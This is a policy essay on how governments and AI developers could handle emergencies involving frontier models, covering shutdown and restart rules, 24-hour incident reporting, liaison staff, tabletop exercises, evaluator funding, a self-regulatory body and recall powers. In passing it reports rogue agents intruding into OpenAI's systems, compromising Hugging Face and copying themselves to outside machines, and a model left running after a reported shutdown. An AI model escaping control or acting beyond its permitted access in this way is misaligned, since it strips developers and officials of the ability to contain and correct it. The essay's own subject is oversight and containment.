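Supporters of strict control over restarts tend to overlook that it discourages shutdowns. An engineer who knows that a model takes a minute to switch off but a week of meetings to switch back on will hesitate to switch it off. If officials want early stops, they should let a company quickly reverse a precautionary stop, provided it can show that the alarm was false, and keep the slower procedure for cases in which something did go wrong. A developer could abuse this by calling every incident a false alarm, so officials would have to check some of those claims afterwards.

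### Companies without a mandate, officials without knowledge

Critics of delegation say that a company has no right to make these decisions. No voter chose the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic. In a bad enough emergency, somebody must choose between protecting the users who need a model and protecting the strangers it might harm. Those strangers have no contract with the company and no way to remove its directors. Good results don't fully answer this objection, because people can reasonably want a say in who decides even when the decision turns out well.

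The objection is much stronger against some powers than others. A company that cuts off its own agents is managing its own property, and most people would think it negligent not to. American law already gives the job of emergency shutdown at chemical plants to "qualified operators", who are private employees. After a refinery fire in 2012, California decided in advance who should have the power to shut down a refinery unit in an emergency, and under what conditions. It required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

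Governments could answer much of the objection in the same way. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that the rule was written at a calm moment. Legislators could likewise list events, such as agents reaching an outsider's computers, after which a developer must stop. The company would then apply a public rule instead of its own preferences. It would still have to interpret the rule, because nobody can list in advance everything that agents might do.

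The government's own mandate also needs strengthening. Perez finds that no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system that is already running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need emergency capacities of their own, such as the ability to shut down a data centre running a rogue AI. If a government without such a power also refuses to delegate to developers, the result might be that nobody acts.

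Developers reply that officials don't know enough to overrule them. They can point out that an official who has never seen the system may order a stop that leaves half the agents running, or one that destroys the evidence needed to find the rest. If officials instead approve whatever the company proposes, their review adds delay but no oversight. Officials' lack of knowledge is the strongest argument for delegation, and it is nearly decisive for decisions that must be made within minutes.

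But specialists also misread their own systems. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the pipes, and the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water. The cause was a toxic chemical, and four workers died. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026. People who have seen many harmless alarms may be slower than a newcomer to take the next one seriously.

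Officials also know some things that developers don't, such as which hospitals have no backup or whether a foreign intelligence service is already using the flaw. That knowledge matters little for cutting off a runaway agent but a great deal for deciding whether to resume service. By then, officials have had time to bring in specialists who can examine the repair.

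## Choosing safeguards where trust is weak

A government without its own specialists may have to leave decisions to a developer whose record doesn't justify that trust. Safeguards can narrow this trust deficit. Some make the developer more likely to act well, for instance because an outsider is watching. Others help officials decide faster and with fewer mistakes, so they can leave fewer decisions to the developer.

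### Reporting within 24 hours

A legal duty to report bad news makes governments less dependent on a company's willingness to share it. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing claim by claim that it poses no unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the model can't help a programmer who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the model, and make every relevant developer fix the same weakness.

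The broad definition of an incident is the best part of this proposal, because it includes near misses. State laws arguably did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, since it injured nobody. Under Ortega's definition, OpenAI might have had to file a report by 6 July 2026, the day after its staff dealt with agents that had intruded into its own research systems. That was five days before agents compromised Hugging Face. But Ortega's scheme applies only to publicly available models, and most of those agents ran on an internal prototype. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal models too, and the events of July are a strong reason to require them to do so.

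The agency would receive many trivial reports and need staff to read them at night. Companies would also have a reason to write claims so vague that nothing could weaken them. A deadline has no effect until the company notices the problem. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a 24-hour limit starting then would have expired on 21 July, the day it told the public.

Fear of punishment may also delay reports. Under the European code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). American legislators could easily adopt the same rule.

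The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, warns that "reporting is not response", because no federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have since begun to address this gap. In October 2026 they listed ten voluntary practices for handling rogue agents, from preparation to recovery, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

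### Liaison staff and secure channels

A developer also needs to know whom to call. Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators, but left out CISA, which ordinarily works with those operators on cyberattacks (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Experts quoted a month later in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) thought the force could struggle without CISA.

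CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that national security agencies use the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, as a point of contact. This would save the agencies from maintaining a separate relationship with each company. But xAI did not belong to the Forum when Lawfare checked its membership, and an intermediary can garble a message, as TEPCO's liaison did at Fukushima. Officials should therefore also have a direct line to each developer in an emergency.

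A government could go further by placing a security-cleared official at each developer and inviting an engineer from each to work at its testing centre. For the six companies in the Joint Commitment, this would take about a dozen people, who would learn one another's systems and vocabulary before anything went wrong. The official might come to adopt the company's view of its own risks, so the posting should probably last no more than a year or two. The company might worry that its secrets would reach hostile parts of the government, and a written limit on who may see them would help.

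The channel has to work even if the company's network is compromised. Staff dealing with an intrusion like the one into OpenAI's own cloud systems in July shouldn't discuss it on a system the agents may be reading. Separate phones and a printed contact list would cost almost nothing. Governments need similar links with one another, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend back-channels modelled on the "red phones" of the Cold War.

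CSET also proposes a secure line for employees who see their company breaking its commitments, and CNAS wants Congress to give such employees more legal protection. Officials could compare what callers report with the chief executive's account, though some callers will be mistaken or have a grudge.

### What governments learned from exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises that RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so to act against the company it would have to admit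 its own failure. In the second round, a competitor's equally capable model appeared, with few safeguards and weights that anyone could download, and the ministers lost the leverage they had had over a single developer.

The officials spent time debating what they were facing because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would make an AI incident a national crisis. They could not assess FlowGPT independently and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They also did not know which critical systems were most exposed. Talks with other countries were too slow to help. The players found specific advice for the most exposed organizations more useful than a broad warning or silence. These findings are valuable, but the developer was fictional, so they don't show whether a real one would respond to officials.

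American exercises support the same conclusion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players wanted faster technical analysis and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten later RAND exercises, with 119 participants, on the accidental release of a virus designed by AI.

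Companies and officials have practised together at least twice. CISA held the first exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024 without disclosing the scenario, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators (CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*). Keeping scenarios secret is normal, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether anyone practised withdrawing a model.

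Britain helped to develop the European exercises but has said little about its own plans. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked how the government coordinated preparations for losing control of an AI system. In a reply on Parallel Parliament, the minister described UK AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million, but no mechanism for responding. The incident arrangements that Britain announced in October may provide one.

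Developers also rehearse by themselves. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that OpenAI confirmed its teams work through a range of scenarios. But top AI executives, according to Curi, are planning for a public and political revolt after a disaster, and their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. This planning is useful to the companies but does little to prepare anyone for the first hours of an emergency.

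A better exercise would bring together the people who would take the calls in an emergency, and sometimes only their deputies. Halfway through, the organizers could announce that the chief executive had been fired, or that a model the company had reported as switched off was still running. OpenAI has experienced both. The exercise would mainly require a day of senior people's time, several times a year. The main danger is that participants would do well because they had helped to write the scenario.

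### Agreeing on triggers

An AI plan could borrow the six-level scale from the American plan for cyber incidents. The scale runs from white, for an insignificant or unconfirmed incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives (Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). Officials and developers could attach a duty to each level. For example, if agents reached any computer outside the company, that might count as yellow and require a phone call within an hour. If they began copying themselves to outside machines, that might count as red and require the developer to stop all related work.

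Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry of response plans. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside for it. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between plans. A participant could post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

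Mengesha expects companies to resist specific plans, because vague ones preserve their freedom and their bargaining power with regulators. Each company would also pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit. If a trigger causes too many false alarms, people will push to relax it, and a plan that nobody updates becomes a formality. It seems wiser to start with a few scenarios and test them in exercises than to try to cover everything.

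### Evaluators, and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and the Joint Commitment separately requires outside auditors. In an emergency, an evaluator who already knows a company's systems could check the company's claims for officials. Such an evaluator might, for example, have noticed earlier that OpenAI had missed one model version when it shut down the others in July.

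One problem with outside reviewers is that developers often pay them. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen notes that companies have bought testing services from the same organizations that review them, and have hired away their staff by offering better pay. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated.

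Nguyen proposes that companies fund an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Because the companies could still stop giving, Nguyen and the two co-authors recommend contracts that tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to internal models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either the money or the access. They also recommend that only money from outside the industry fund the work of defining what counts as safe.

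A bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead require large developers to retain a licensed auditor that reports to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The developer would apparently still hire its own auditor, but an auditor that could lose its licence for a careless audit has a reason to be strict. CAISI would need enough staff to detect careless audits.

Evaluators also create risks. An organization that can examine every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. A clean audit can also reassure officials about a system that has since changed, so Nguyen and colleagues prefer continuous monitoring and certifying a company's processes to certifying a particular model.

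### Self-regulation with a public supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's idea. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

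*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the fullest design, for a regulatory body whose rules every frontier developer would have to obey. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board by two or three, and only the board could remove them, which would give some protection from a vindictive president. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for the body, so no single developer could cut off its funding. It could offer engineers about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

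Salaries like that might let it keep enough experts to check a developer's repair within a couple of days, which could shorten an outage. But it would be poorly suited to directing an emergency response, because its disputes would go through a process designed to reach settlements, and Thomas leaves the suspension of a released model to the supervising agency. Thomas would build that agency from part of CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department, whose secretary took Anthropic's models offline, so Anthropic might not regard the agency as neutral.

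Critics disagree about how such a body would go wrong. Some expect the industry to capture it, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that even independent board members can drift away from public priorities. The Cato Institute expects the government to take it over, as happened in finance after Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. Industry capture is the greater danger in an emergency. INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, was most effective at Peach Bottom after a regulator had closed the plant.

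### A power to recall models

None of these arrangements can force an unwilling company to withdraw a model. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But a model can pass its tests and prove dangerous later. Another bill would require a kill switch on advanced AI. The bill has support from both parties and some companies, Curi reports, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

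A good recall law would provide the published standard and the right of appeal that the June 2026 order against Anthropic lacked. It would list the events that justify a recall, such as agents escaping or criminals using a model to attack hospitals. The order would take effect at once, and officials would have to explain it in writing the same day and say what repair would end it. If the reasons were secret, they would give them to company staff with clearances. A judge would hear the company within a week, and the order would lapse after a month unless the court extended it. The model would stay offline during the appeal.

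Courts can probably move that fast. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's first designation of Anthropic in the same month that Hegseth made it. But a hearing cannot restore the days of access users lost, and weights that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled. A government might also use the power against a critic, which is why the expiry date and the judge matter.

### What each position assumes

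Supporters of voluntary accords value their speed. The White House and six companies agreed on the Joint Commitment without waiting for Congress, and can revise it just as easily. In August, when the administration was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, lawmakers called its approach "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds want the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

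Advocates of supervised self-regulation argue that the industry can write technical rules faster and better than officials can. The case for direct command is that time may be short. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which players who thought the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's usual processes.

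| Position | What it assumes about developers | What it assumes about the government |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accords | They will keep promises when doing so is expensive | It will not punish companies for being open |
| Binding law | They need penalties to report bad news and accept tests | It can write clear rules and update them |
| Supervised self-regulation | They know most, and will police rivals if someone watches | It will step in when the industry goes easy on itself |
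| Direct command | They will not act in time, but their engineers will obey | It understands the systems and will give the power back |

The record contradicts each of these assumptions at least once. Command depends on the strongest assumptions about officials, and in June 2026 officials wrote an order covering foreigners when they wanted the models offline for everyone. Accords depend on the strongest assumptions about companies. They are a reasonable way to agree on phone numbers and exercises, where both sides want the same thing, but a weak way to get a company to report an embarrassing failure early.

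### China's four phases

Chinese planning starts with the disaster rather than with how much power to leave with companies. A national emergency plan published in February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's general emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. A national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that it updated in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

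Zhang and colleagues caution that much of the technical work remains to be done, and that Chinese rules mainly address content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. The state would also still depend on companies to tell it the truth, and a company could mislead officials even if they had the power to command it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can hack or copy themselves, but has not published the results.

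The four phases are nonetheless a useful checklist for other governments. Evaluators and tests before release help with prevention, incident reports and liaison staff help with warning, and exercises and the power to recall a model help with response. Recovery has received the least attention, even though approving a restart takes more trust than stopping a model. CNAS recommends a standing review after each incident, but no American official is regularly responsible for deciding when a model may return.

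### What can start now, and what needs a law

Each developer and government could exchange emergency contact lists and test them within days. They could agree on a few triggers in one meeting, and the developer could set its systems to preserve logs automatically.

Within months, they could run a joint exercise, obtain clearances for liaison staff and sign contracts that guarantee evaluators funding and access. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to let developers form an early version of the self-regulatory body without breaking antitrust law. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that meet the body's standards.

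Only a law can bind a developer that refuses to cooperate. Congress would have to create a national reporting duty with penalties, protect whistleblowers, make membership of a self-regulatory body compulsory and authorize recalls with a right of appeal. In exchange, states might lose some of their power to regulate AI. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) reports that a draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June paired duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models. That trade would be bad for emergency planning if the federal reporting duty were weaker than California's or New York's.

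Congress may not act until after a disaster. Curi reports that AI executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. Officials who want those laws to include a right of appeal and an expiry date should have their own draft ready.
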